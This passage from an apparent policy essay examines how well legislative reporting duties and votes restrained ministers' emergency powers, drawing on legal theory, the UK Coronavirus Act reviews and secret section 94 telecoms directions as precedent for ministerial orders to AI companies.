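The American law professors Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), doubt that legislatures add much. They borrow from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis, the idea that legislatures "come too late" to a crisis. They argue that beforehand, no group of legislators has a strong reason to spend time on rules for an event that may never happen. Once a crisis begins, the legislature is too large and slow to manage it, so it gives the executive new powers. The executive also stretches old laws. In 1933 President Roosevelt regulated the banks under a 1917 Act on trading with the enemy. In 2008 American officials used a 1932 lending law to take over the insurer AIG, by structuring a purchase as a loan.

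They think rules written in advance do not last either. After Watergate, Congress passed several Acts to restrain presidents, but the outrage cooled and later Congresses lost the will to enforce them.

Posner and Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* that presidents still face restraints, according to a review by Huq (2012), *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*. Presidents want re-election, and those who cannot stand again worry about their place in history. They also need voters to believe in their good faith, although voters cannot see most of what a president sees. A president with good motives can earn that belief by doing things that one with bad motives would be unwilling to do, such as sharing power with opponents or publishing information. Posner and Vermeule (2007) made this point about good faith earlier, in their article *The Credible Executive*.

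This second half of the theory gives reporting duties more value than the first half seems to. If public opinion is what restrains ministers, the public has to find out what they did, and a compulsory report is a fairly dependable way to inform them. Publishing the report would then matter much more than the vote in Parliament. On this theory, ministers who acted in secret would face almost no restraint unless they chose to disclose what they had done.

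Huq accepts that law often fails to bind presidents, but argues that law and politics work together and that neither has much effect alone. He gives examples of presidents and their officials behaving as if Congress mattered. In September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, for legislation. Congress later blocked President Obama's plan to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay by barring the Pentagon from spending money to transfer detainees.

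These are good examples of legislative power but weaker evidence for oversight after the fact. In both, the executive still needed money or new legal authority from Congress. A minister who already holds an emergency power may need neither. The Cato Institute records that majorities in both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration, by 248 to 181 and 53 to 36, but fell short of the two-thirds needed to override his veto, so the declaration stayed in force.

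In a later blog post, *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, Posner complained that readers had caricatured the book, which never claimed that presidents face no constraints. He still expected that any new statutes restraining the presidency would erode, as those of the 1970s had.

Posner and Vermeule think their account applies to other countries only as far as they resemble the United States. In Britain party discipline is tighter, so governments lose fewer votes. But a prime minister, unlike a president, can lose office when the governing party's MPs withdraw their support. Public anger reaches British ministers partly through their own backbenchers, who hear it from constituents, and a debate gives those backbenchers a chance to pass it on. It may therefore be impossible in Britain to tell whether Parliament or public opinion restrained a minister, and a reporting duty could help both do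 so.

### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross has proposed a different kind of check, the "extra-legal measures" model, which *The compulsion of legality* (2009) takes up in a discussion of Schmitt. The model assumes that emergencies sometimes require officials to do what the law forbids. Gross would let them do it if they admit it publicly. The people, directly or through the legislature, would then either approve the act or make the official answer for it. Because officials cannot know which will happen, breaking the law remains a risk, and they should do it only when they really believe it is necessary.

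One approach treats a minister's illegal emergency act as unlawful until the minister admits it and someone approves it. The only restraint is the minister's expectation of how others will react. But the officials who most need restraining are the least likely to admit what they did, and a legislature that shares their fear may approve almost anything. Posner and Vermeule point out that during the American Civil War, Congress ratified presidential actions that were illegal or close to it, and also gave the president large new powers.

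Gross's model is also of little use where Parliament has already passed a broad power, because a minister who can lawfully order a company to isolate an AI model has no illegal act to admit.

### Rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), an essay written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, proposes a check that grows stronger with time. A simple majority of the legislature could keep a state of emergency going for two or three months. Extending it for the next two months would take 60% of the votes, the extension after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

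Ackerman's main aim was to stop emergencies from becoming permanent, but he also expected the scheme to make them milder from the start. Presidents who know they will soon need the opposition's votes have a reason to avoid abuses that would lose them. The scheme also lets nervous legislators vote for the emergency at first, when opposing it looks unpatriotic, and later oppose extending it on the grounds that they have already supported it twice.

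In the House of Commons, which has 650 seats, the 60%, 70% and 80% thresholds would be 390, 455 and 520 votes if every member voted. A government with 400 MPs could reach 60% alone, but would need 55 MPs from other parties to reach 70% and 120 to reach 80%. The scheme therefore removes the usual objection that ministers always win these votes.

The tougher vote also has a drawback that Ackerman saw, which is that a president who needs the opposition's votes has more reason to hide embarrassing facts from it. In the worked example, tripling the chance of a penalty raised the expected penalty to 13.5. If the tougher vote also made the minister more secretive, and the chance of disclosure fell from 90% to 20%, the expected penalty would be 0.2 × 0.15 × 100 = 3. That is below the 4.5 under the plain reporting duty, so the tougher vote would deter misuse less.

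Ackerman's answer was to give the opposition the information as well as the votes:

- Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees. They would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the majority would pick one.
- The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to all documents.
- The committees would report to the whole legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary.
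- After the emergency, an inquest with an opposition majority would publish a report within a year.

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objected that Ackerman's own view of politicians ruled out his proposal. If politicians are as prone to panic, and as keen to exploit it, as Ackerman believed, it is unclear who would pass such a law or leave it alone when the next attack came. In Britain, an ordinary majority could repeal the thresholds. The proposals about committees and documents look more robust, since they could do some good even if the government won every vote.

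### Keeping the law in force

In *The Constitution of Law*, Dyzenhaus argues that judges, legislators and ministers share a duty to keep public power within basic legal principles, in emergencies as much as at other times. Where ordinary courts are badly placed to judge, as with secret intelligence, he argues that the three branches should design an institution that can. His example is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal with security expertise that heard challenges from foreign terrorism suspects whom the government had detained without charge.

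Dyzenhaus uses "black hole" for a situation in which the law offers no protection. In a "grey hole", a procedure exists but protects nobody, like a tribunal that approves whatever the government decides. He considers grey holes to be black holes in disguise, which let a government claim that it is acting lawfully. A report to Parliament with all the substance removed would fit this description, because the minister could still say that Parliament had received it. A duty to make such a report might therefore be worse than no duty, although even a bare count of secret orders gives a later inquiry somewhere to start.

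The American record after 2001 gives little reason to rely on a shared sense of duty to restrain the executive. According to Posner and Vermeule, the courts were conspicuously silent on counter-terrorism policy until 2004. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008, after the president had become unpopular and the fear had faded, and even then it ordered more legal process rather than anyone's release.

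### What would count as restraint

Anticipated reactions are hard to study because, when they work, there is no confrontation to observe. If ministers never lose a vote on an emergency measure, it could equally be because they make only measures that Parliament would accept or because Parliament accepts whatever they make.

How much a legislature appears to restrain a government also depends on the baseline used. Posner and Vermeule note that after 11 September, Congress gave the Bush administration substantially less than it asked for, but still granted large new powers compared with the law before the attacks. Vermeule (2008) found that the British government also got less than it wanted in the Terrorism Act 2006. But a government that expects to bargain can ask for more than it needs and concede the rest.

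Some events would be better evidence than a count of votes, though each has possible innocent explanations:

- **Ministers withdraw or narrow a measure** shortly before or after they have to defend it. The threat may simply have eased, so the timing and the stated reasons matter.
- **Ministers make a concession to win approval**, such as a shorter time limit. It counts for more if it takes away something they had planned to use.
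- **A report exposes a misuse**, and something changes as a result. Exposure with no consequence shows only that disclosure worked.
- **Ministers let a power lapse** when they could have renewed it. This means little if nobody was using the power.

Internal government papers would be even stronger evidence. If officials advised against an order because the minister would have to defend it in the Commons, the minutes may record that advice, and an inquiry can obtain them years later. Comparing a government's measures during a single emergency can also help. If it took more care over those it had to bring to Parliament within weeks than over those it could keep to itself, scrutiny would be a likely reason.

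## Did Parliament's reviews restrain ministers during Covid-19?

The Covid-19 pandemic allows a rough comparison, because ministers used two laws side by side and had different duties to Parliament under each. The Coronavirus Act 2020 came with regular reports and renewal votes. The lockdowns rested on the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which only set a deadline for Parliament to approve each set of urgent regulations. In two years neither House voted down a measure under either law. Ministers sometimes changed course, but the clearest changes followed revolts by Conservative backbenchers, and there is little evidence that a report led to any change.

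### Two laws with different checks

The Coronavirus Act was a collection of loosely related measures. It let retired nurses return to work, allowed courts to hear more cases by video, extended sick pay and postponed local elections. It also contained severe powers, including those to close schools, ban gatherings and detain people who might be infectious.

The government offered MPs later reviews partly to make up for the short time they had to debate the Coronavirus Bill. The bill ran to about 350 pages, and the government allowed 13 hours to debate it. *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom* (Grez Hidalgo, de Londras and Lock, 2022) compares this with the anti-terrorism bill that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was about a third as long and received more than 58 hours.

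The Act provided for two-monthly reports, six-monthly votes and a two-year sunset clause. It also provided for the Lords to debate a longer report after a year, on a motion that only took note of it. The two-monthly reports had only to give the "status" of each provision and state that the minister was satisfied that this status was appropriate, according to the wording quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Two-Monthly Reports*.

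The 1984 Act required no regular reports and no renewal votes. Its main parliamentary check was the made affirmative procedure, with its 28-day deadline.

The more elaborate reviews therefore applied to the less important law. The lockdown would have continued even if MPs had refused to renew the Coronavirus Act.

### Regulations first, debates later

The Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard, 2020-2022* (2020) counts 582 coronavirus instruments that ministers laid before Parliament up to 3 March 2022, under 140 Acts. Only 27 of the instruments came under the Coronavirus Act.

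Ministers could bring 537 of the 582 instruments (92%) into effect without Parliament's prior approval. Of these, 417 used the negative procedure. By convention, ministers lay such instruments at least 21 days before they take effect, but they broke this convention 228 times. Another 118 instruments used the made affirmative procedure, 100 of them under the 1984 Act. Only 44 went to Parliament in draft. In 66 cases, the law was already in force when ministers laid it.

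The first national lockdown shows how long approval could take. Ministers made the regulations on 26 March 2020, the day after Parliament rose for Easter. The Commons first debated them on 4 May, 39 days later, and the Lords on 12 May. The recess, which did not count towards the 28-day limit for approval, lasted four weeks, as the American law site Just Security noted. The police could fine people under the rules throughout that time, and ministers had amended them once before MPs debated the original version.

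The government counted 127 coronavirus instruments between 1 March and 20 July 2020, more than one for every working day (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Leader of the House*, 2020). In September 2020 ministers changed the boundaries of one local lockdown, in Blackburn and Bradford, twice within 12 hours. They amended the rules for international travellers more than 50 times before replacing them in May 2021. No legislature could debate changes at that rate, and any debate it did hold might concern a version that no longer applied.

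Only one of the 118 made affirmative instruments seems to have missed its deadline, according to the Hansard Society. It amended the self-isolation rules in late 2021 and lapsed because of a "clerical oversight" in scheduling the vote. Ministers replaced it in January 2022. The deadline did make ministers hold debates they might otherwise have skipped, but it seems to have ended no other instrument.

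The Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee considered every instrument that either House could approve or annul, and listed 534 of them as related to the pandemic. It drew the House's attention to those that worried it, but it could only report. In its 2021 report on emergency powers, the House of Lords Constitution Committee found that ministers had made most of the new law through secondary legislation, often without prior approval, and that this made scrutiny much harder. It also criticised the government for blurring the difference between legal rules and official advice, which weakens oversight because advice needs no approval from Parliament.

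### The three renewal debates

MPs debated renewing the Coronavirus Act three times, and the government won comfortably each time.

| | 30 September 2020 | 25 March 2021 | 19 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for debate | 90 minutes | 210 minutes, shared with at least three other motions | 90 minutes |
| Result | Renewed, 330 to 24 | Renewed, 484 to 76 | Renewed without a recorded vote |
| Committee reports on the pandemic published by then | 23 | 74 | 85 |
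| References to those reports in the debate | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Mentions of human rights | 14 | 10 | 4 |

The figures on reports and rights come from Grez Hidalgo and colleagues.

The government chose to limit these debates to 90 minutes. When MPs complained in September 2020, the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, said that the rules of the House fixed the length and that neither he nor the Speaker could change it. The Speaker then told MPs that the debate could have been longer and that he would have agreed to extend it. Thirteen months later, ministers again scheduled 90 minutes.

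The March 2021 debate was longer, but it also had to cover new lockdown regulations, which included a ban on most foreign travel, and arrangements for remote participation by MPs. Lock, Grez Hidalgo and de Londras (2021), in *Parliament's One‐Year Review of the Coronavirus Act 2020*, point out that MPs therefore had to judge how one law had worked, decide whether to pass another, and settle their own procedures, all in the same debate. For most of it, backbenchers could speak for no more than four minutes each.

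MPs could also only accept or reject the motion as a whole. The Conservative MP David Davis had warned of this in March 2020 and proposed letting the House end some provisions and keep others, but the government did not accept the idea. A year later, Hancock told MPs that a vote against renewal would remove protection from eviction, stop virtual court hearings and cut sick pay for people who were isolating.

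He left out that a vote against would have given ministers 21 days to end the provisions. Parliament had passed the coronavirus bill in three days, so in principle MPs could have rejected the package and passed the popular parts again. The Labour MP Dawn Butler had introduced a replacement bill, drawing on a draft by the human rights group Liberty. The government gave it no parliamentary time, and the minister who closed the debate did not mention it. But MPs who voted no would still have risked losing the popular parts, because the government controlled the timetable and so would have decided what the new bill contained.

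The timing and accuracy of the government's two-monthly reports made matters worse. *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19*, a report by the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, came out shortly before the first renewal debate and was close to a briefing for it. It set out which powers MPs might want to examine, including those on detention and elections, which documents they would need and what criteria they could use to judge the Act. It also dealt with when the two-monthly report should appear. Ministers then laid the third two-monthly report on 30 September, the day of the debate (UK Government, *Two-monthly report on the status on the non-devolved provisions*, 2020).

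In March 2021, ministers published the 68-page annual report three days before the vote. In it, they said they would end regulations that let the police and intelligence agencies keep some people's fingerprints and DNA for longer. Steve Brine, a Conservative MP, welcomed this in the debate. On 19 April, during a recess, the government published a correction saying it was ending only one of the two sets of regulations and keeping the other. MPs therefore had no chance to object before the vote.

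The following autumn, ministers also had to correct the ninth report, which had misdescribed the insurance cover for vaccination staff (UK Government, *Ninth Two-Monthly Status Report on the Coronavirus Act*, 2021). Neither mistake looks deliberate, but MPs could not rely on the details in the reports.

### Why so little came of the reviews

Grez Hidalgo and colleagues made the most thorough study of the Act's passage and reviews. They read the official record of just under 28 hours of debate, nearly 20 of them at Westminster and the rest in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had to consent to parts of the bill. They searched the speeches for references to human rights, either by name or through phrases such as "vulnerable groups", and for the use of evidence, such as committee reports or work by experts and charities.

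MPs had asked for more scrutiny but hardly used the reports the law provided for it. No MP mentioned any of the ordinary two-monthly reports in the three renewal debates, although House of Commons Library briefings had pointed members to them. The annual report was mentioned twice. The study describes the two-monthly reports as sometimes unreliable and short on self-criticism, but still full of information on how ministers were using the powers.

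The MPs' conduct can be defended. An MP with four minutes to speak will probably choose a constituent's story over a government table. The first debate was mostly about a different law, because Conservative MPs used it to demand votes on lockdown rules. Those rules mattered most to the public, so MPs were arguably right to spend their time on them. The study gives no figure for how often MPs cite committee reports in ordinary debates, so it is hard to tell how much the pandemic made things worse.

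The method is also limited to what people said in public, as Grez Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge. Ministers had agreed to the six-monthly votes, and to allow religious burials, after private talks that left few traces in the record. If the reviews ever made a minister drop an idea before announcing it, a search of speeches would not show that either.

The researchers reject the view that emergencies make scrutiny impossible. Doctors had found the first British case on 29 January 2020, so the government had almost two months to prepare a bill. The lockdown did not depend on the Coronavirus Act, because ministers already had the 1984 powers. The researchers blame the government for its choices over timetables and the all-or-nothing motion, and MPs for wasting the chances they had. They think both groups lacked what they call a constitutionalist mindset, a willingness to respect limits even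 when nobody can enforce them. They think the reviews were much like Dyzenhaus's grey holes.

The choices they describe were real, but "mindset" is a vague cause and hard to test. A simpler explanation may be enough. The government had won an 80-seat majority three months before the pandemic, so ministers could count on winning votes. They also controlled the timetable and had written a motion that nobody could amend. Any government in that position would be tempted to act the same way. Better attitudes would help, but a rule letting the Speaker or a committee set the length of the debate would not depend on them.

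The debates in the other three legislatures, where committees representing the parties set the timetable, support this reading. In Northern Ireland the debate on the bill had no fixed limit and lasted about four and a half hours. Two committees of the Scottish Parliament questioned ministers in public before members voted. Scottish members also got the Scottish government to promise regular reports, and to promise two-monthly reports and six-monthly reviews in Scotland's own emergency legislation. The government kept these promises. Scottish members had less formal power than MPs, since they could only give or refuse consent, but they asked for something specific while ministers still wanted their votes.

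### Schedule 21

Schedule 21 of the Coronavirus Act allowed officers to remove or detain potentially infectious people for testing. It is the best case for judging whether the reports did any good, because police forces misused it from the start and the misuse is well documented.

In spring 2020, after newspapers reported several wrongful convictions, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, checked every charge under the new coronavirus laws. It found that all 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act were wrong (ITV News, *Every person prosecuted under Coronavirus Act was 'wrongly charged', CPS admits*, 15 May 2020). According to the law magazine The Justice Gap, there was no evidence that the people charged were potentially infectious, as the offence required. The CPS withdrew 31 of the cases. The other 13 had already ended in convictions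 and went back to court.

Two weeks later, on 29 May, ministers published their first report under the Act. They said that use of Schedule 21 had been "minimal", with fewer than 10 cases in England, and called the schedule a useful part of the available powers (UK Government, 2020). Their entry on Schedule 21 did not mention the 44 charges.

Both numbers may have been accurate. The fourth report, the UK Government's *Two monthly report on the status on the non-devolved provisions* (2020), makes clear that its figure, again fewer than 10, counted uses by public health officers. Police officers had brought nearly all the charges. So ministers reported health officials' careful use of the power but left out its unlawful use by the police. This was lawful, since the Act only required them to report on each provision's status. In the same report, Hancock stated that he was satisfied that the provisions'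 status was appropriate.

By August 2021 the Crown Prosecution Service had reviewed 295 completed cases under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them had been wrongly charged, according to its *Coronavirus review findings, March-August 2021*. It had dropped 240 of them. The police used the lockdown regulations far more often, and 445 of the 2,098 cases reviewed under those regulations, about one in five, were wrongly charged.

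The reports probably could not have prevented much of this. According to the CPS's *October's coronavirus review findings*, 90% of the Coronavirus Act cases it reviewed in October 2020 dated from March or April, so the police had brought most of those charges before the first report existed. Journalists and prosecutors found the problem and corrected it case by case, while the courts were still dealing with the people concerned. This was "fire alarm" oversight, although the CPS responded rather than Parliament.

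The two-monthly reports seem to have had little effect on what ministers did with the power afterwards. MPs raised wrongful prosecutions and the use of Schedule 21 in the March 2021 debate, but they had evidently not learned of them from the reports. The Health Secretary kept the power, and the motion gave MPs no way to remove it without also ending sick pay and help for tenants. Schedule 21 expired on 9 December 2021, according to the eleventh report, which lists the provisions the UK Government dropped after the third renewal debate. That was almost 19 months after the CPS first announced that every charge was wrong.

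The police, not ministers, misused the power, and requiring ministers to report will always be a weak way to control thousands of officers. But ministers could have ended the power at any point. They would have found that decision much harder to put off if they had been required to report the number of charges and how many the CPS had found to be wrong.

### When ministers gave way

The strongest evidence that Parliament restrained ministers concerns votes held before rules took effect. In September 2020 Sir Graham Brady, who chaired the committee of Conservative backbenchers, tabled an amendment to the first renewal motion. It would have required ministers to let Parliament debate and vote on new lockdown rules before they applied. Fox (2020), in *Building on the 'Brady amendment'*, wrote of growing concern that ministers were sidelining Parliament. The Speaker did not allow a vote on the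 amendment, partly because he thought it could create legal uncertainty, though he rebuked the government for its treatment of the House. But enough Conservatives supported Brady to put the government's majority at risk, and Hancock promised that Parliament would vote first on significant national measures wherever possible.

Ministers then mostly kept the promise when they had a few days to spare. MPs approved the second national lockdown by 516 to 38 on 4 November 2020, the day before it began, and voted on the new system of local tiers on 1 December, also a day ahead. When ministers were in a hurry, MPs voted after the rules were already law. On 20 December, while Parliament was in recess, ministers imposed much tighter rules on London and the south-east. The third lockdown became law in the early hours of 6 January 2021, and the Commons approved it later that day by 524 to 16.

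This was a real concession, because it took up ministers' time and exposed them to defeat. They made it to avoid losing a vote, which is evidence that Parliament restrained them. But the words "wherever possible" left ministers to decide when it applied, and it had no legal force. Although MPs could not usefully amend the renewal motion, the debate gave Brady an occasion to make the demand, because it set a date by which the government needed its own MPs' votes.

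Ministers also ended some powers early. At the first renewal debate, Hancock announced that he would remove provisions that made it easier to detain people in England under mental health law. By the second debate, the government had proposed ending 12 of the Act's provisions that were outside the devolved governments' control, and by the third it had ended or proposed to end 20. Grez Hidalgo and colleagues accept that the regular reviews may have given ministers a timetable for deciding what to drop, and the dates fit this.

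However, the powers ministers gave up were mostly of little use to them. According to the fourth report, the mental health provisions had not been needed. Schedule 22, which allowed ministers to ban gatherings, was among the powers that expired in December 2021. UK ministers had not used it up to the end of 2020, because the 1984 Act did the same job. Giving up an unused power still prevents a later minister from misusing it, but it shows little about whether Parliament could have made ministers give up a power they wanted to keep.

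The biggest revolt came on 14 December 2021, when the Omicron variant was spreading. The government asked MPs to approve a Covid pass, which would require people to show proof of vaccination or a negative test at nightclubs and large events. The Commons agreed by 369 to 126, but about 100 Conservatives voted against. The government would have lost if Labour had opposed the pass.

On 20 December 2021 the cabinet discussed stricter rules for England and decided not to introduce any before Christmas. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened theirs around the same time. The Covid pass ended in late January 2022. By early March, according to the Hansard Society, ministers had also laid regulations to cancel compulsory vaccination for health and care workers, another measure that about 100 MPs had voted against on 14 December.

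The backbenchers' vote probably mattered, and may well have helped to stop another lockdown, but it is impossible to say how much because several other things were happening at once. Ministers knew that new rules might depend on Labour votes, which is embarrassing for any government and dangerous for a prime minister whose own MPs can remove him. But booster vaccinations were also speeding up, and early evidence suggested that Omicron was less likely than earlier variants to cause severe illness. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, was losing authority over reports of parties in Downing Street during earlier lockdowns. Compulsory vaccination also threatened to drive out health service staff who could not be replaced.

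The MPs who rebelled did not need a report to do so. They and many of their constituents knew what the rules were and disliked them. The MPs also voted just before the Covid pass took effect, so this was scrutiny in advance. The government made the regulations on 13 December, corrected errors in them on 14 December and brought them into force the next day.

The Act's two-year limit passed in March 2022. Ministers let most of the remaining temporary provisions expire, but extended a few, including some about inquests and court hearings, and had already begun to make others permanent. The limit worked in that ministers had to decide on each provision and justify any extension. But by then the government had dropped its remaining restrictions in England and was telling people to live with the virus, so it had little reason to want more time. An earlier limit would probably not have restrained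 ministers more. If it had fallen in January 2021, in the middle of the worst winter of the pandemic, they would almost certainly have asked for an extension and, with 524 MPs supporting the lockdown, got it.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry's answer

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its report on political decision-making on 20 November 2025. In its announcement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, it called for more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers. It recommended approval in draft for "substantial and wide-ranging powers" under public health law, which would include lockdowns. Governments could depart from the draft procedure only under clear criteria and with safeguards such as two-month expiry dates and reports every two months.

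Requiring approval in draft would turn Hancock's promise into a rule, and clear criteria for exceptions would replace "wherever possible". This part of the proposal is the most likely to make ministers think again, since between 2020 and 2022 they faced serious threats of defeat only when they needed votes. Short expiry dates would make them ask again every few weeks as conditions changed, although with a large majority they would usually win. The two-monthly reports are the weakest part, at least if they copy the old ones, which ministers wrote for two years and MPs did not cite. Extending the reporting duty to the 1984 Act, which contains the lockdown powers, would still be an improvement. It would help more if ministers had to report how police and officials had used a power, including mistakes, and had to publish the report some weeks before a vote.

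In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government agreed that emergency law needs proper parliamentary oversight and said that earlier Acts had "successfully" used expiry dates and reporting duties to balance scrutiny with speed. The history of the Coronavirus Act only partly supports that claim. The expiry date worked, but the reports omitted the worst misuse of the Act's powers, and ministers had to correct at least two of the reports.

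The government pointed to new guidance for civil servants on drafting such powers, but left the choice of safeguards to whichever government faces the next emergency. That government will have the same reasons as the last one to act before Parliament debates its measures. Under the 1984 Act as it stood in the pandemic, a lockdown imposed at the start of a recess could again be in force for more than a month before its first debate.

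## What happened when ministers could give telecoms companies secret orders?

During the pandemic, MPs and everyone who had to obey the rules could read them, but an order to one company can stay secret for years. From 1998, British ministers used secret orders to telecoms companies to collect phone and internet records in bulk. The law required ministers to lay every order before Parliament unless they thought disclosure would do harm, and they did not admit the practice until November 2015. This is the closest British precedent for orders to AI companies, and clause 55 of the 2026 cyber security bill contains nearly the same duty and exception.

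### The wording of section 94

The government privatised British Telecom under the *Telecommunications Act 1984*, and section 94 of the Act let ministers keep some control. After consulting a telecoms company, a Secretary of State could give it any direction that seemed "requisite or expedient" for national security or for relations with another country. The company had to obey regardless of its other duties under the Act, and ministers could compensate it from public money. Directions had no expiry date. In 2003 Parliament tightened the test by requiring directions to be necessary and proportionate.

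The minister had to lay a copy of every direction before both Houses, unless the minister believed that disclosure would be against the interests of national security, foreign relations or somebody's business. National security and foreign relations were also the only grounds for giving a direction, so the reason for an order could also be the reason for hiding it. Clause 43 of the 2026 bill would create the same overlap. The minister alone decided whether to withhold a direction, and the Act did not require anyone else to see it. The minister could also forbid the company to mention a direction.

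### What ministers used it for

GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, first obtained a direction in 1998 and sought more after the attacks of 11 September 2001. MI5, the domestic security service, used the power from 2005. The companies handed over records of who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not the content of the communications. Most of the records concerned people of no interest to either agency.

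The records were useful. GCHQ told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance, that about 5% of its original intelligence reports drew on them. Theresa May, as Home Secretary, credited them with helping MI5 uncover a 2010 plot against targets that included the London Stock Exchange.

None of these bulk-data directions can have been laid before Parliament under the 1984 duty, because laying a document makes it public. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found in *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016) that the government did not publicly acknowledge using directions to collect bulk data until November 2015.

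In April 2014 David Davis, a Conservative MP, asked how many directions ministers had given, amended or renewed since the last election. James Brokenshire, a Home Office minister, replied that the government did not comment on security matters, according to UKPOL's *David Davis* (2014). Two weeks later he answered a question about which body received copies of the directions in order to oversee them. He said ministers did not lay directions before Parliament if disclosing them would do harm, and again declined to comment (Parallel Parliament, 2014). So MPs could not learn how many directions there were or whether anybody was checking them.

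The companies could not raise the alarm either. Some may never have seen the order they were obeying. The tribunal later found that GCHQ had shown or sent the order to the company in only some cases, and had often passed on the order's requirements orally.

### The few who knew

Ministers had told the Intelligence and Security Committee, but its members could not share what they knew. Nick Clegg, deputy prime minister until 2015, later said that only a tiny handful of cabinet ministers had known.

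The other outsiders were the commissioners, senior judges who reviewed the agencies' surveillance. GCHQ told one of them, Sir Swinton Thomas, about the directions in 2004 and asked for his advice. In letters to the Home Office, he said that collecting and storing the records did not interfere with the right to private life if nobody looked at them. The tribunal disagreed 12 years later. No opposing lawyer contested his opinion at the time, because nobody on the other side knew about it.

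Later commissioners inspected the databases every six months, but the one mainly responsible looked only at how officials used the data, not at whether the minister should have given the order. A second commissioner examined the orders, but did not audit them in detail. The tribunal decided that this divided supervision had been inadequate until after July 2015, and that the Intelligence and Security Committee, which had been briefed in secret, was "no replacement" for adequate supervision.

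### How the orders came to light

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the American intelligence agencies, and several British reviews of surveillance followed. By early 2015 the prime minister, David Cameron, had asked a commissioner to oversee the section 94 directions. The Interception of Communications Commissioner (2015) disclosed the request that March, confirming that directions existed but not what they contained. The same month, the Intelligence and Security Committee called for reform of the 1984 arrangements. The campaign group Privacy International was already suing the government over other large collections of personal data, and added section 94 to its case in September.

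While presenting a draft surveillance bill to the Commons on 4 November 2015, May mentioned that it would replace a power under which "successive Governments" had approved access to bulk records (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 4th November 2015*, 2015). Andy Burnham, replying for Labour, asked about bulk storage in general but did not mention section 94. When another MP asked for the date of the latest direction and the number of people it affected, a minister answered that the Intelligence and Security Committee had been briefed (Parallel Parliament, 2015).

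One reason for the timing was that a different law, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014, was due to expire at the end of 2016 under a sunset clause. The government therefore needed a new surveillance Act and had to decide what to put in it. The leaks, the lawsuit and the reviews also added pressure, and nobody can say which mattered most. The duty to lay directions before Parliament played no visible part.

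May argued that disclosure would have revealed capabilities to Britain's enemies. The disclosure in November 2015 may have done harm that outsiders cannot see. But the agencies went on collecting the data afterwards, which suggests that Parliament could have known the power existed, and roughly how ministers used it, without making it useless.

### The commissioner's 2016 review

Sir Stanley Burnton, then the Interception of Communications Commissioner, published his review of section 94 in July 2016. He was satisfied that ministers had given every direction for a proper purpose. All the directions in force at the time required companies to supply records regularly. In 2015 MI5 made 20,042 applications to search the data it held, covering 122,579 items.

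Burnton was much less happy with the paperwork. The agencies had no standard procedures and no adequate list of directions. The Foreign Secretary's orders were far wider than what GCHQ actually asked companies for, and nothing limited how long an order could last. He also criticised MI5 because the officials who approved searches were not independent enough of the investigations.

In response to these criticisms, MI5 agreed to a new approval procedure, and on 14 October 2016 the Foreign Secretary replaced all his bulk-data directions with more specific ones, as Burnton had recommended. Both agencies also set up a central record of each direction, with its date, the minister, the company and what the company had to do, according to the Interception of Communications Commissioner's report for 2016. Inspectors who visited GCHQ in April 2017 found its submissions to the minister "highly detailed".

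This is much better evidence of restraint than anything in the Coronavirus Act's reports, because ministers narrowed orders they wanted to keep. Burnton does not deserve all the credit, though, because the government had just received a draft of the tribunal's judgment when the Foreign Secretary signed the new directions. The tribunal published the judgment three days later, holding that the whole system had breached the right to private life until November 2015.

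### Who was really choosing the data?

Privacy International continued its case, which revealed a practice that even the review had missed. In 2017 a GCHQ witness stated that the Foreign Secretary had always decided which data companies must provide, and that officials' part in the process was "purely formal". The tribunal asked for details, and six months after his first statement the witness accepted that in a number of cases the minister had signed a general order and GCHQ had chosen the data itself. Under cross-examination he said that he had not fully read the file.

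The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Final Judgment July 2018* (2018) treated this as an unlawful transfer of power. If GCHQ needed certain kinds of record and the minister signed an order covering everything on the company's network, GCHQ was making the real decision. Burnton, who had apparently had the same files, had reported that the supporting papers specified the data and that the Foreign Secretary approved each change. The tribunal found that this was not always true.

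The tribunal said that if GCHQ had given the commissioners the same wrong information it gave the tribunal, the commissioners had not been overseeing what GCHQ was really doing. A parliamentary committee would have been in a worse position, because exposing the error took a determined opponent, a lawyer appointed to help the tribunal, and the power to question the witness in public.

According to the same judgment, the Foreign Secretary told GCHQ in June 2013 to send him a review of the directions every six months. The first, in February 2014, was a short table. By 2015 the reviews named each company, described the data and gave examples of what GCHQ had done with it, and some led GCHQ to stop collecting particular feeds. The tribunal concluded that, through these reviews and a rule requiring his approval for changes, the minister had in substance taken back the decision by November 2015.

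So a regular report can restrain the people who write it. GCHQ reported to someone who could see the secret material and cancel the order, whereas an MP reading one of the Coronavirus Act reports could do neither.

Section 94 lost another legal challenge after it was repealed. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the bulk transfer of such records to security agencies, and in *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021) the tribunal applied that ruling to section 94.

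### Judges instead of Parliament

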